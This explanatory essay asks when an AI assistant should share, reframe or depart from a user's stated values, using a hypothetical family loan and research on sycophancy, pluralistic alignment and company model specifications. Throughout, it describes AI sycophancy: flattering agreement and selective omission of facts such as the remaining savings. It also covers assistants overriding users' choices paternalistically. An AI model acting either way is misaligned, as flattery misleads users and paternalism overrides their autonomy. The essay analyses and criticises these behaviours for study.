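# When an AI Assistant Should Agree With a User's Values and When It Should Depart From Them

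## What it means for an assistant to share or depart from a user's values

An AI assistant is a program, such as Claude or ChatGPT, that replies in ordinary language to what a person types. People often ask for help with their own lives, and few of these requests have a neutral answer. *Values in the wild*, a research summary from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gives the example of a worker who wants advice on a conflict with a boss. The reply can lean towards assertiveness or workplace harmony, and a useful reply that leans towards neither is hard to write. The researchers started with 700,000 conversations and removed those that were purely factual or otherwise unlikely to involve values, which left about 44%.

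Users often mention what they value, such as that they are religious, that they would rather have time than money, or that loyalty matters to them more than anything. The assistant can express that value in its answer, avoid the subject, or go against the value, and people who think about these systems disagree about which it should do. Here, an assistant "shares" a value if its answer expresses it, whether or not a language model holds values the way a person does.

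### The loan

In a hypothetical case, a user with $25,000 in savings tells an assistant that their brother has asked to borrow $20,000. The user says that "family comes first" and asks whether to lend him the money.

Some months later the user comes back. The brother has missed payments, and the user is hurt and wants comfort more than a plan. Later still, the user asks whether family should come first at all.

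The user wants advice in the first scene and emotional support in the second. The last scene raises the problem of persuasion, because the user has opened the value itself to discussion and the assistant's reply may change it. A policy that suits one scene can be badly wrong in another. For example, reminding the user that $20,000 is four-fifths of their savings is appropriate in the first scene but close to cruel in the second.

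### Two questions inside "should I lend?"

The user's opening question has at least two parts. The first is how likely the brother is to repay. This is a question of fact, and the answer depends on his income, his other debts and what he did with earlier loans, not on the user's devotion to family. The second is whether the risk is worth bearing for a brother. This is a *value-relative question*, one whose right answer depends on what the asker values.

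Some made-up numbers show how the parts fit together. Suppose the brother has a 60% chance of repaying in full and will otherwise repay nothing. The expected loss is 0.4 × $20,000, or $8,000. Two people can accept that figure and still part ways, both quite reasonably: one thinks $8,000 a fair price for standing by a brother, the other would not pay it for anybody. But suppose the assistant puts the chance of repayment at 90% because the user sounds so devoted. The expected loss falls to $2,000 in the conversation and stays at $8,000 in the world. (The average also hides the shape of the risk. The user will end up with either $25,000 or $5,000, and how bad it is to be down to $5,000 depends partly on rent and job security and partly on how the user feels about living without a cushion.)

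A value-relative answer can still be wrong. If the user has children, "family comes first" may count against the loan, since the savings protect the children too. An assistant that goes straight from that phrase to "lend him the money" may have misread the user's values.

The line between facts and values is also less clear than the arithmetic suggests. "He would never let me down" sounds like loyalty, but it is a prediction, as is "he'd never forgive me if I said no". Still, the line is useful, and some researchers who test language models now draw a similar one. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants that remember details about their users, separates excessive deference on facts from excessive deference on values. It tests for the first with false claims related to a user's profile and for the second with exaggerated claims about what matters.

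### What the user says and what the user would say on reflection

*Expressed values* are what a user says or clearly implies matters to them in the conversation. A user who types "family comes first" while deciding whether to lend their brother a large sum has expressed one. *Reflective values* are those the user would endorse after informed and unhurried thought. After a quiet week and a look at the brother's debts, the same user might still put family first but decide that such a large loan is a poor way to do it.

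Nobody can read a user's reflective values directly from a transcript, so an assistant, or the company that trains it, has to infer them. The inference is easy to abuse, because most of us suspect that other people would agree with us if they thought a little harder. Because the two kinds of value can differ, there is reason both to look beyond what a user says and to be wary of anyone who claims to have done so.

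### Convergence, divergence and a theory about accents

*Convergence* means becoming more like the other party, in manner or in substance, as when an assistant picks up a user's casual tone. *Divergence* means keeping or increasing a difference, as when an assistant keeps writing formally to a user who writes in slang. *Manner* is how something is said, including tone, vocabulary and warmth. *Substance* is what the speaker judges true, good or advisable. An assistant that tells an upset user "ugh, that's a horrible spot to be in, and I'd still keep the money" has converged in manner and, if the user hoped for different advice, diverged in substance.

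This vocabulary comes from communication accommodation theory, a body of research on how people adjust to one another when they talk. The theory holds that people shift their speech towards someone whose approval they want, as when a job applicant's accent drifts towards the interviewer's, and away from someone they wish to keep at a distance. Howard Giles, a social psychologist, started it in the early 1970s. His *Curriculum Vita* (2026) lists a 1971 doctoral thesis on "accent evaluation and accent change", and *Speech Accommodation Theory*, by Giles, Mulac and colleagues, dates the first publications to 1973, including a demonstration that accents converge in an interview. The theory had been renamed from "speech" to "communication" accommodation theory by 1987, according to *Communication Accommodation Theory* by Gallois, Ogay and Giles (2005). The fifty-year review by Giles and Gardikiotis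 (2025), also titled *Communication Accommodation Theory*, covers nonverbal behaviour, dress, and talk between people and machines.

Coupland writes in *Accommodation theory* that the theory was, in its earliest forms, strictly a model of how people modify their style of speech. The early literature mentions opinions only in passing. Giles ends *A New Approach to the Dynamics of Speech* by remarking that people also laugh at tasteless jokes and agree with others' "dubious statements", but he offers these as non-linguistic parallels that should be explored. In *Communication, context, and consequence*, Giles, Coupland and Coupland list features on which speakers converge, such as speech rate, pauses, posture and nodding, and only one entry mentions opinions. Even in the recent review's table of a dozen new studies, values are listed among the things studied for only one, on Javanese mothers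 and daughters preparing for a marriage.

Applying the theory to an assistant's values is an extension that needs an argument, because there are at least two reasons to doubt it. First, a judgement, such as that a loan is safe, can be wrong in a way that an accent can't, so an assistant that converges on a user's judgement risks adopting a mistake. Second, the theory explains human convergence largely by a wish for approval and divergence largely by a wish to assert an identity, and we can't simply assume that software has either wish. The other half of the theory, about how people react to convergence and divergence, might still apply, because the user is a person.

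Accommodation researchers noticed long ago that speakers can match a listener's manner while diverging from them in substance. Giles describes French-speaking shoppers in Montreal who used fluent English to ask English-speaking sales clerks for a French-speaking clerk instead.

Gallois and colleagues distinguish divergence proper, in which a speaker accentuates a difference, from "maintenance", in which a speaker carries on as before whatever the other person does. The broad sense of divergence used above covers both. An assistant that gives the user the same advice about the loan that anyone else would get is practising maintenance, while one that goes out of its way to argue with the user is diverging in the narrower sense. The same research also describes *overaccommodation*, adaptation that the recipient feels goes further than is wanted or appropriate. An assistant that worked the user's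 love of family into every later reply, including one about a spreadsheet, would probably be overaccommodating. Because this depends on how the recipient feels, the same reply may grate on one user and please another.

### Agreement that pleases

*Ingratiation* is trying to be liked in order to gain something, for example through flattery or feigned agreement. If the brother praises the user's generosity just before he brings up the $20,000, he is probably ingratiating himself. Whether an act is ingratiation depends on the motive. In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, Vonk gives the example of helping a friend study for an exam, which is ingratiation if you do it in the hope of borrowing the friend's car rather than simply to help.

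That test does not work well on an assistant. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems have no conscious goals or social position to advance. It traces their excessive agreement to training data, optimisation objectives and design choices that favour agreement over accuracy. The company selling the assistant, rather than the assistant itself, may well gain from pleased users. It makes more sense to judge the answer itself. *Sycophancy* is agreement or approval that pleases the user and goes beyond what the evidence and reasons support, such as telling the user that the brother is sure to repay when nobody has mentioned his finances.

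Du and colleagues sort sycophancy by what the system agrees with, which can be a false claim (that Sydney is the capital of Australia), a bad inference (that one failed exam ruins a future) or an emotion, as when it tells a user who is furious with a colleague that anyone would be just as angry. All three could arise in the loan case. The brother's prospects are a matter of fact, "family comes first, so I must say yes" is an inference, and the hurt over missed payments is an emotion.

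The hard part is telling sycophancy from agreement that is perfectly in order. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces how researchers' measures have widened, from how often a model repeats the answer a user prefers to whether it excessively validates the user's self-image and actions. But a bare count of agreement cannot show whether the agreement was deserved. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test with three conditions, all of which must hold:

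1. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a picture of themselves.
2. The response shifts towards that cue in more than tone or politeness.
3. The shift does material damage to what they call epistemic integrity, for example by leaving a premise unexamined, overstating certainty or dropping a relevant alternative.

In the loan case, the cue is "family comes first", and a reply that begins "then helping him fits what you care about" shifts towards it. If the assistant also mentions the $5,000 that would be left and asks about the brother's debts, the third condition for sycophancy isn't met and the agreement is fine. If it leaves those points out because the user seems to want a yes, the reply is sycophantic, even if every sentence in it is true.

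This definition seems to take the right form. It depends almost entirely on the third condition, though, and applying that condition takes judgement. Li and colleagues tried their scheme on only 48 items, in a test they rightly call preliminary. The scheme is also much easier to apply to the loan than to the user's last question, since no one can look up whether family should come first.

*Value mirroring* is a more neutral term for an assistant expressing the same value as the user. For example, if a user says that family comes first and the assistant talks about the importance of standing by a brother, it is mirroring the user's value. *Values in the Wild* (2025), the full paper behind Anthropic's summary, uses the term in this sense. Mirroring may or may not be sycophantic. Anthropic's researchers measured how often Claude does it, but they concede that their results do not show which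 instances are sycophantic.

An assistant has several alternatives to mirroring a user's values. *Reframing* acknowledges the user's value but offers another way to see or apply it. For example, putting family first could mean helping the brother renegotiate his debts. *Principled divergence* means openly departing from a stated value for a reason that would apply to any user, as when the assistant says it would advise anyone against lending four-fifths of their savings. *Reticence* means that the assistant declines to give its own opinion on a contested question of value. If asked whether family should come first at all, a reticent assistant might set out what people have said on each side without taking a position.

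### Three positions

One view is that the assistant should serve the user's own values and help them live by what they care about, even when others would choose differently. Another is that it should bring the same values to every conversation and adapt only its manner to the person. A third is that it should challenge the user's values, because people who hear only their own values repeated back have little chance to test or improve them.

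Part of this dispute is moral, about autonomy and honesty, and no experiment will settle that part. But the positions also rest on different guesses about matters of fact:

- How well do expressed values track reflective ones, especially when a brother is waiting for an answer?
- Does agreement earn people's trust, or does it start to look like ingratiation, and can they recognise flattery when it comes from a machine?
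- When the assistants now in use mirror a user's values, how much of it is sycophancy?
- Do people decide better, or feel better, after agreement or after a challenge?
- If an assistant does argue with its users, whose values do they end up with?

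## The case for serving the user's own values

The user has to live with the decision about the loan. They will have to get by on $5,000 if the brother never repays it, or face him at the next family dinner if they say no. The assistant faces neither consequence and has never met the brother. Reasonable people disagree about how much one owes a sibling, and it's hard to see what would entitle an assistant, or the company behind it, to decide that for the user.

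Supporters give different reasons for this position. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) argue in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* that personal questions often have no single correct answer, so what counts as a helpful response "depends on who is asking". They sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found a tension between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that when someone faces a hard choice, a good assistant does not "try to optimize that person's life" but helps them choose with the best information available. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) raises the political question of how to align AI with human values (make it act in accordance with them)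 without letting some people "simply impose their views on others".

Another argument is that an assistant that sets the user's values aside is less neutral than it looks. It falls back on values that somebody else put there, and it may do so with millions of people at once. Developers train assistants partly on ratings of their answers, and very few people may supply those ratings. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, report that five contractors supplied half the data for one well-known system and about 20 workers supplied 80% for another. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Those datasets are old now, and some developers have since written down the principles they want, but people chose those principles too. This argument shows only that the default values are somebody's, and the reason to prefer the user's values is that the user has to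 live with the result.

### Six things an assistant could serve

"Serve the user" is vague, and Gabriel's paper is the usual place to go for help. It separates six possible targets for an AI system, here applied to the loan:

1. *Instructions.* The assistant does what the user literally says. Told to write a message agreeing to the loan, it writes one.
2. *Expressed intentions.* It does what the user means. If the user wants to help without starting a row about money, the message deals tactfully with repayment.
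3. *Revealed preferences.* It does what the user's behaviour suggests they prefer. The user has bailed the brother out twice, so it assumes they want to do so again.
4. *Informed preferences.* It does what the user would want if they were rational and informed, for example about the brother's other debts.
5. *Interests.* It does what is objectively best for the user, which may well mean protecting the savings.
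6. *Values.* It does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society".

Gabriel finds fault with using instructions, intentions, behaviour or informed preferences as an AI's guide. Following instructions literally can end badly, as it did for King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Intentions can rest on bad information. Behaviour is hard to interpret because many different sets of preferences would explain the same choices. For example, someone who has lent money twice may be generous or may be unable to say no. Somebody has to correct a person's actual preferences to get informed ones, and a fully informed person can still want something harmful.

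People broadly agree that security and close relationships are in a person's interests, but that agreement is little help with the loan, which sets the user's security against a close relationship.

Gabriel prefers the sixth target because moral principles can leave people room to direct the system while setting limits. But the phrase "the individual or society" doesn't settle the hard question of what to do when the two differ. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's definition of values is hard to put into practice, and instead defines values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely means to something else. By this definition, "family comes first" is a value but "lend him $20,000" is not, so an assistant can take the value entirely seriously and still question the loan.

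Gabriel only partly supports the view that the user's values should decide what an assistant does. He aims to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, and such principles might well restrict what a user can ask for. He was also writing mostly about systems that act for people rather than advise them. Still, his list shows that the view has two different versions. One is to serve the values a user expresses, which is close to his second target, and the other is to serve the informed preferences or interests behind them.

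### Serving the values a user expresses

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to accommodate people who disagree. An Overton pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population would, so if 40% of Canadians would lend money, it might say "lend" 40% of the time. A steerable model answers in a way that faithfully reflects a given value or perspective, such as the belief that family comes first.

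Personalisation is steering towards one particular user, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) associates steerable pluralism with "user sovereignty" and treats the model as a container for whatever values the user brings.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh show how this can work in practice. They use Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which sorts human values into 19 kinds, and a 57-item questionnaire that measures how much a person cares about each. Scores are relative to the user's own average, so a negative score means the user cares less about that value than about most others. A language model then rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplies that rating by the user's score for the value.

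Suppose (the numbers are made up) that the user scores 1.0 on caring for people close to them, 0.6 on personal security and −0.4 on tradition. The loan might rate 1 for care, 1 for security and 0.5 for tradition. Multiplying each score by its rating gives 1.0, 0.6 and −0.2. The system picks the top two, care and security, and prompts the assistant to align its advice with them and give tradition less weight.

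This method is attractive because it draws on more than the user's last message. This user mentioned only family, but the assistant's instructions would cover security as well. But if another user scored −0.4 on security, the instructions would be to play security down, and the reply might then skip over the $5,000 that would be left, even though that figure belongs in the answer whatever the user values.

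The researchers tested the method on 152 value profiles, chosen for variety from a survey of 959 Americans. Advice written with the selected values matched the profiles better than advice written with no personal information, with the person's demographics, or even with the complete profile. A match means that the advice expresses the user's priorities, but it doesn't show that the advice leaves the user better off.

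It's also unclear how long steering lasts. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. Without steering, the models tended to favour independence over security. When the researchers steered the assistant one way and the simulated user pushed the other way, the side that matched the model's original leaning often won, and early successes often faded or reversed. These models are well behind the best current ones, and the researchers measured values from the models' internal activity rather than from their replies. If the result carries over to leading assistants, users who prize independence will get more faithful service than users who prize security, which is awkward for the view that an assistant should serve everyone on their own terms.

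Users can also correct an assistant themselves. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024) describes people who challenge biased statements by their AI companions and try to align the companions with their own values. The user in the loan case might object, "He's my brother, stop talking about him like a credit risk." That is a fair complaint about tone, but the assistant should still consider whether the brother will repay. An assistant that simply follows corrections may change its tone and also stop considering repayment.

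Almost everyone thinks there are some values an assistant should not serve. Sorensen and colleagues want models that people can steer "within an acceptable range", which might exclude hate speech, for example. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers: fixed restrictions set by governments or international bodies, then the provider's own rules, then whatever the user wants within those. Such limits seem sensible when a user wants help harassing someone, but they don't resolve the loan case, because lending your savings to your brother is legal and providers are unlikely to forbid it.

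In the loan case, the expressed value may be a poor guide to what the user cares about. The user may have typed "family comes first" ten minutes after a tearful phone call, or may be repeating the brother's phrase. A month ago, they may have told the assistant that they never want to be broke again. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that an assistant that maximises what users express will reinforce momentary impulses, including ones they would later reject. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that preferences can be "adaptive", meaning that people adjust what they want to what they expect. A user who has always been the one who pays may no longer see refusing as an option.

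Defenders can reply, correctly, that adults have a right to make decisions in a hurry and for bad reasons. That would be a strong argument if the user had said they were making the loan and asked only for help with the bank transfer. But the user asked whether to lend, so they presumably wanted more than their own first thought repeated back to them.

### Serving the values a user would hold on reflection

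The second version tries to serve the user's reflective values or long-term interests, which can conflict. After a month's thought, the user might decide to give the brother the money outright, knowing they will be worse off for it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer the most careful argument for looking behind what people say they want, though their conclusion is slightly different. They dispute the assumption that aligning an AI system with a person means satisfying that person's preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, often on the spot. The user had no settled preference between lending the $20,000 and keeping it, and had to form one when the brother called. The user's preferences may also be incomplete, because they may find neither option better and yet not regard the two as equal.

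An obvious fix is for the assistant to serve the user's informed preferences instead. This works when a preference changes because the user has learnt something, such as that the brother owes another $40,000, but not when the user's values change. Suppose that in two years the user cares less about family and more about independence, without having learnt any new fact. Neither the earlier self nor the later one is better informed, so the assistant cannot choose between them by asking what the user would want if informed. If the assistant instead serves whatever the user wants at present, it risks changing those wants in the process.

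Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant rather than match anyone's preferences. They suggest what this involves:

- It does not presume to be certain what the person prefers or values.
- It accepts that some choices are hard, helps the person to make an informed one, and stays agnostic about which option is best.
- It respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values change without manipulating them.
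- It respects other people's values and preferences too.

Such an assistant would help the user find out about the debts and think through both outcomes, and would then leave the decision alone.

This approach is attractive but has two difficulties. First, staying agnostic makes sense only if the choice is hard, and the assistant has to judge whether it is. If the brother has already defaulted on three loans and the user's rent is due on Friday, most people would say the choice isn't hard at all, and an assistant that declined to say so would be letting the user down. Second, somebody has to decide what a good assistant is. The paper leaves this to negotiation among everyone with a stake. That may be right, but it means the user's values govern the advice only within a standard that other people have set.

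Versions that appeal to users' long-term interests have a bigger problem, which is who has the authority to define those interests. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues that AI should support human flourishing, leaves open when a system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of their longer-term good, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define that good. Until these questions are answered, the developer will in practice decide what a user's long-term interests are.

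Reflective values at least belong to the user, but the assistant has to guess them. *Full-Stack Alignment* cautions that a system inferring people's "true" values without firm constraints may project arbitrary interpretations onto them. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system for inferring users' motivations, notes that AI outputs often mask subjective judgements with authoritative phrasing, which can make a guess hard to spot. For example, "What you really want is for your brother to stand on his own feet" sounds like insight into the user, but it may be the assistant's own opinion.

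### Twenty people look at an AI's picture of their values

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested how well a language model could guess people's values from their chats. They recruited 20 people in their twenties to chat for about a month with "Day", a friendly chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4 whose instructions did not mention values. The participants sent an average of 159 messages each, about work, food, exams and partners, and filled in the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire. The researchers then used a language model to fill in the same questionnaire on each person's behalf, based on that person's chats.

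The model's estimates of people's values correlated moderately with their own answers, at about 0.58. On a six-point scale, the estimates matched those answers exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random guesses would come within one point between a third and a half of the time.

For the loan, the model's accuracy on particular values matters more than its average. The model was within a point on 76% of the answers about caring for people close to you, but on only 59% of those about personal security and 49% of those about wealth. With 20 participants these differences are rough, but they suggest that an assistant might judge the user's feelings for the brother fairly well and have little idea how much the savings matter to the user. The model also tended to overestimate how much people valued independence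 and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Liscio and colleagues found that what models express also leans towards independence, so an assistant may be especially likely to misread a user with traditional views about family.

The participants were more impressed than these numbers justify. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. When they compared two unlabelled charts, one from their own questionnaire and one from the model, five chose the model's as more accurate. Some had good reasons. One woman, for example, realised she had misread several questions that the model had read correctly.

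Others seem to have deferred to a fluent explanation. One man had rated a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never brought the subject up. When he read this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The model had treated his silence as indifference, and he began to doubt a value he had reported himself. A later overview, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), calls such on-the-spot revisions a clear case of automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's judgement. The original study also raises the concern that a system may record a passing state, such as a student's exam stress, as a lasting trait, and that the person may come to see themselves that way.

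The model may sometimes have been right when it disagreed with a participant. The questionnaire measures how people describe themselves on one occasion, and those answers aren't reflective values either. Perhaps the man really doesn't care much about national stability. We can't tell from the study whether he had learnt something about himself or had been talked into this view, and neither could an assistant talking with him.

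Another result favours asking people over guessing. The researchers had a model answer questions in each participant's voice, once using the month of chats and once using only the questionnaire scores. Participants then rated how much each answer sounded like them, on a scale where 100% means "very much like me". The questionnaire version scored 73%, nearly as high as the chat version's 77%, though the questionnaire took only a few minutes.

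Questions can help users form their values as well as report them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people form their preferences in new situations by reflecting, and uses dialogue to help them do so. If that is right, an assistant meant to serve a user's reflective values should spend less effort predicting what the user would value on reflection and more effort helping the user reflect.

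### The loan under both versions

An assistant that serves expressed values might reply, "Since family comes first for you, helping him makes sense. Here's how to put the terms in writing." This reply is respectful and quick, and it is what the brother would have wanted the assistant to say. But it is sycophantic because it leaves out the $5,000 and the brother's debts. The assistant should mention both to be honest about the facts, a reason that the user's values do not supply.

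An assistant that guesses at the user's reflective values might reply: "You want to be there for your brother, but deep down you know this would put you at risk. Offer him $3,000." The advice may be excellent, but the assistant has read only two sentences from the user, which isn't enough to support the claim "deep down you know."

A better reply combines elements of both. The assistant treats the stated value as a serious but incomplete account of what the user cares about, gives the facts, and asks a question such as "If he never paid you back, would you still be glad you had lent it?" From an immediate yes, the assistant learns something it couldn't have learnt from a profile, and a user who hesitates learns something too. The question steers the user a little because it dwells on the bad outcome, so a fair assistant would also ask how the user would feel after refusing the loan. If the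 user then asks, "So what would you do?", the assistant should answer and say which parts of its answer depend on a guess about what the user cares about.

Both versions are hard to apply to the user's last question, whether family should come first at all. The first gives no guidance, because the user has just questioned the value they expressed. The second would have the assistant serve whatever the user would conclude after careful thought, but the conversation with the assistant is now part of that thought. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, describe relationships with AI in which people's preferences "evolve through mutual influence". If different ways of answering would leave the user with different values, each of which they would sincerely endorse afterwards, the assistant can't use "serve the user's own values" to choose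 an answer.

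## The case for steady values and an adaptable manner

On this view, an assistant should adapt its tone, vocabulary and warmth to each user but bring the same judgement to everyone. If a user asks whether family should come first, an assistant with its own values can draw on them to say what it thinks, or explain why it would rather not, without first working out which answer the user would later endorse.

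Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, told Big Technology that she has in mind someone like a well-liked traveller who can "adjust to local customs and the person they're talking to without pandering". Such a traveller takes their shoes off at the door and eats what the host serves, but doesn't adopt the host's politics.

An assistant can apply the same judgement to two users and give them different advice. Suppose another user has the same savings and the same sort of brother, but writes, "I grew up broke and I'm never going back." A steady assistant could suggest a small loan to the first user and no loan to this one, because the question is value-relative and the answer depends on each user's priorities as well as their savings. Its estimate of the brother's chances should stay the same, and so should the risks it thinks worth mentioning.

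A careful defender of serving the user's own values could agree so far. The two views differ when the user's values don't cover the case or favor something bad. Suppose the user lends the money and then wants help convincing their spouse that it is still in the account. An assistant that only serves the user's values can object only if those values give it a reason to, and they may not. An assistant with steady values can object because it won't help deceive the spouse.

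A practical argument for steady values is that advice is only useful if it could have gone the other way. In an invented example, the user starts out thinking the loan is equally likely to be wise or unwise. A steady assistant recommends lending in 80% of the cases where it is wise and 20% of those where it isn't, so when the user hears "lend", the chance that the loan is wise rises from 50% to 80%. Another assistant leans towards whatever the user seems to want, and recommends lending to eager users 95% of the time when it is wise and 85% of the time when it isn't. When an eager user hears "lend" from this assistant, the chance rises only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. Worse, the user probably doesn't know which assistant they are talking to, and will trust this recommendation as much as the steady assistant's.

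### How Anthropic arrived at it

Claude 3, released in 2024, was the first of Anthropic's models to go through what the company calls character training. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) explains the thinking behind it, and considers three ways for a model to deal with people who hold very different views:

- *Adopt the views of whoever it is talking to.* Anthropic calls this "pandering and insincere".
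- *Hold middle views*, such as political centrism or a blend of moral theories. This still means training the model to accept one view of the world, even if few people would call that view extreme.
- *Have no opinions on questions of value.* Models pick up leanings in training whether or not anybody intends it, so a model that denies having any gives people a false idea of how objective it is.

Anthropic rejected all of these and decided to train Claude to be honest about whatever views it leans towards after training, while staying open-minded about other people's. Staff wrote a list of traits, including not just saying what people want to hear. Claude then made up messages relevant to a trait, wrote several replies to each message, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the trait. Anthropic used the rankings to train a preference model, a second model that scores replies, and used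 that model to teach Claude the traits. No human rated the replies, though researchers checked closely how each trait changed Claude's behaviour.

The argument against adopting users' views is sound, but it applies to an assistant that pretends to share a value, not to one that helps the user act on that value without claiming to hold it. A vegetarian waiter, for example, can recommend a good steak. Most people who want assistants to serve users' values would accept this kind of help as enough.

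The argument against having no opinions also raises a problem for the option that Anthropic chose. If a model's leanings are partly an accident of training, being honest about them is better than hiding them, but it doesn't make them any less accidental. A user who is told "I lean towards protecting your savings" still needs some reason to think that the leaning is a good one.

### What the companies now ask of their models

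Anthropic has since described the values and behaviour it wants from Claude in much more detail in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it uses in training. The view there is almost exactly the one in this section. Claude should adapt its tone and style to the setting, and even take on a persona when someone asks for one, as a good actor can play many parts, but its underlying values and personality should stay constant.

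Their standard of honesty is stricter than the one most people live by. Claude should basically never tell even a white lie, and it shouldn't create a false impression through selective framing or technically true statements. It can choose what to emphasise and put things kindly, so long as it is "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". These rules cover what Claude sincerely asserts, so writing a one-sided speech at a user's request doesn't count as lying. In the loan example, the assistant can open with the user's generosity, but it can't stop there.

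Askell and colleagues treat flattery and sycophancy mainly as a matter of wellbeing. Technology can easily serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and they don't want Claude to do that, or to encourage reliance on itself that the person wouldn't endorse on reflection. They are just as wary of paternalism and moralising. They think Claude should generally err on the side of a person's autonomy when the person wants help with something legal that is dangerous only to themselves. Lending money to a brother fits that description fairly well, though less so if a spouse or child depends on the savings. So Claude may call the loan a bad idea and then help draw up the terms.

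OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rewrote its counterpart, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. The reason, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that as models take on more, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle cases their instructions don't address. The new version rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

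Two of the changes come close to combining steady values with an adaptable manner. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style can follow the user's preferences. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August had already clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises, and "He would never let me down" is an unsupported premise.

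OpenAI's new Model Spec addresses the problem of guessing at a user's reflective values in its guidance on autonomy. A passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* warns against a model that optimises for immediate approval and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may regret sending. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz sums up the policy as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots.

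The companies differ in how firmly they fix these values. Askell and colleagues don't make honesty one of Claude's absolute constraints, but they say it comes close. OpenAI treats it more as a default. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists the rules against sycophancy and even against lying as "user-level", meaning a user can override them. On Mowshowitz's reading, the ordering of levels is fundamentally the same in the new version. The written rules may therefore entitle a user who writes "I've made up my mind, just be happy for me" to more cheering from ChatGPT than from Claude. This isn't obviously wrong, since the user has asked for the cheering and knows what it is worth, but it does make the values less steady, because they hold only until a user overrides them.

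Neither document describes what the models actually do. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests for measuring the gap. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach a model little about difficult cases. Almost anyone would advise sleeping on an angry email, but the loan is harder because the user may reflect for a month and still want to make it.

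### Reticence

An assistant can also keep its values steady by not sharing all of them. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on every side of deep disagreements. By default, they want Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral words, and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If someone asks for its opinion directly, Claude can politely decline to give it while admitting that it has one. It should also be able to make the best case for a position it doesn't hold, in terms that people who hold it would recognise.

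This reticence applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. The ethics of abortion would be a natural example. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. The constitution's example is the roundness of the earth.

OpenAI draws a similar line. According to Constantin, its model can take a side when a user asks it to and should otherwise approach questions objectively. The February 2025 version of its rules added that the model should generally give context and a range of views on a moral question without taking a stance, but should clearly call fundamental violations of human rights wrong. So some moral questions count as settled too, presumably by very wide agreement, since no measurement can settle them.

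The brother's chance of repaying is uncertain but not contested in this sense, so an assistant that answered "only you can decide" would be dodging the question. But reasonable, informed people disagree about whether family should come first at all because their values differ, so by the letter of the rule the assistant should hold back on that question.

Expecting an assistant to withhold its opinions as a civil servant does seems too strict in practice. That standard suits questions about abortion or an election, where people have good reason to worry about a company influencing the public. It is less suitable when someone has lost money to a brother and wants help thinking about their own life. A friend who replied with a survey of the world's ethical traditions would be no use to them. But a friend advises one person. If a million people ask a model the same question and its answer changes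 the minds of 2% of them, it has changed how 20,000 people treat their families. The best compromise is probably for the assistant to withhold its opinions on public controversies by default, but to give them on personal questions when asked, tentatively and with the main reason on the other side.

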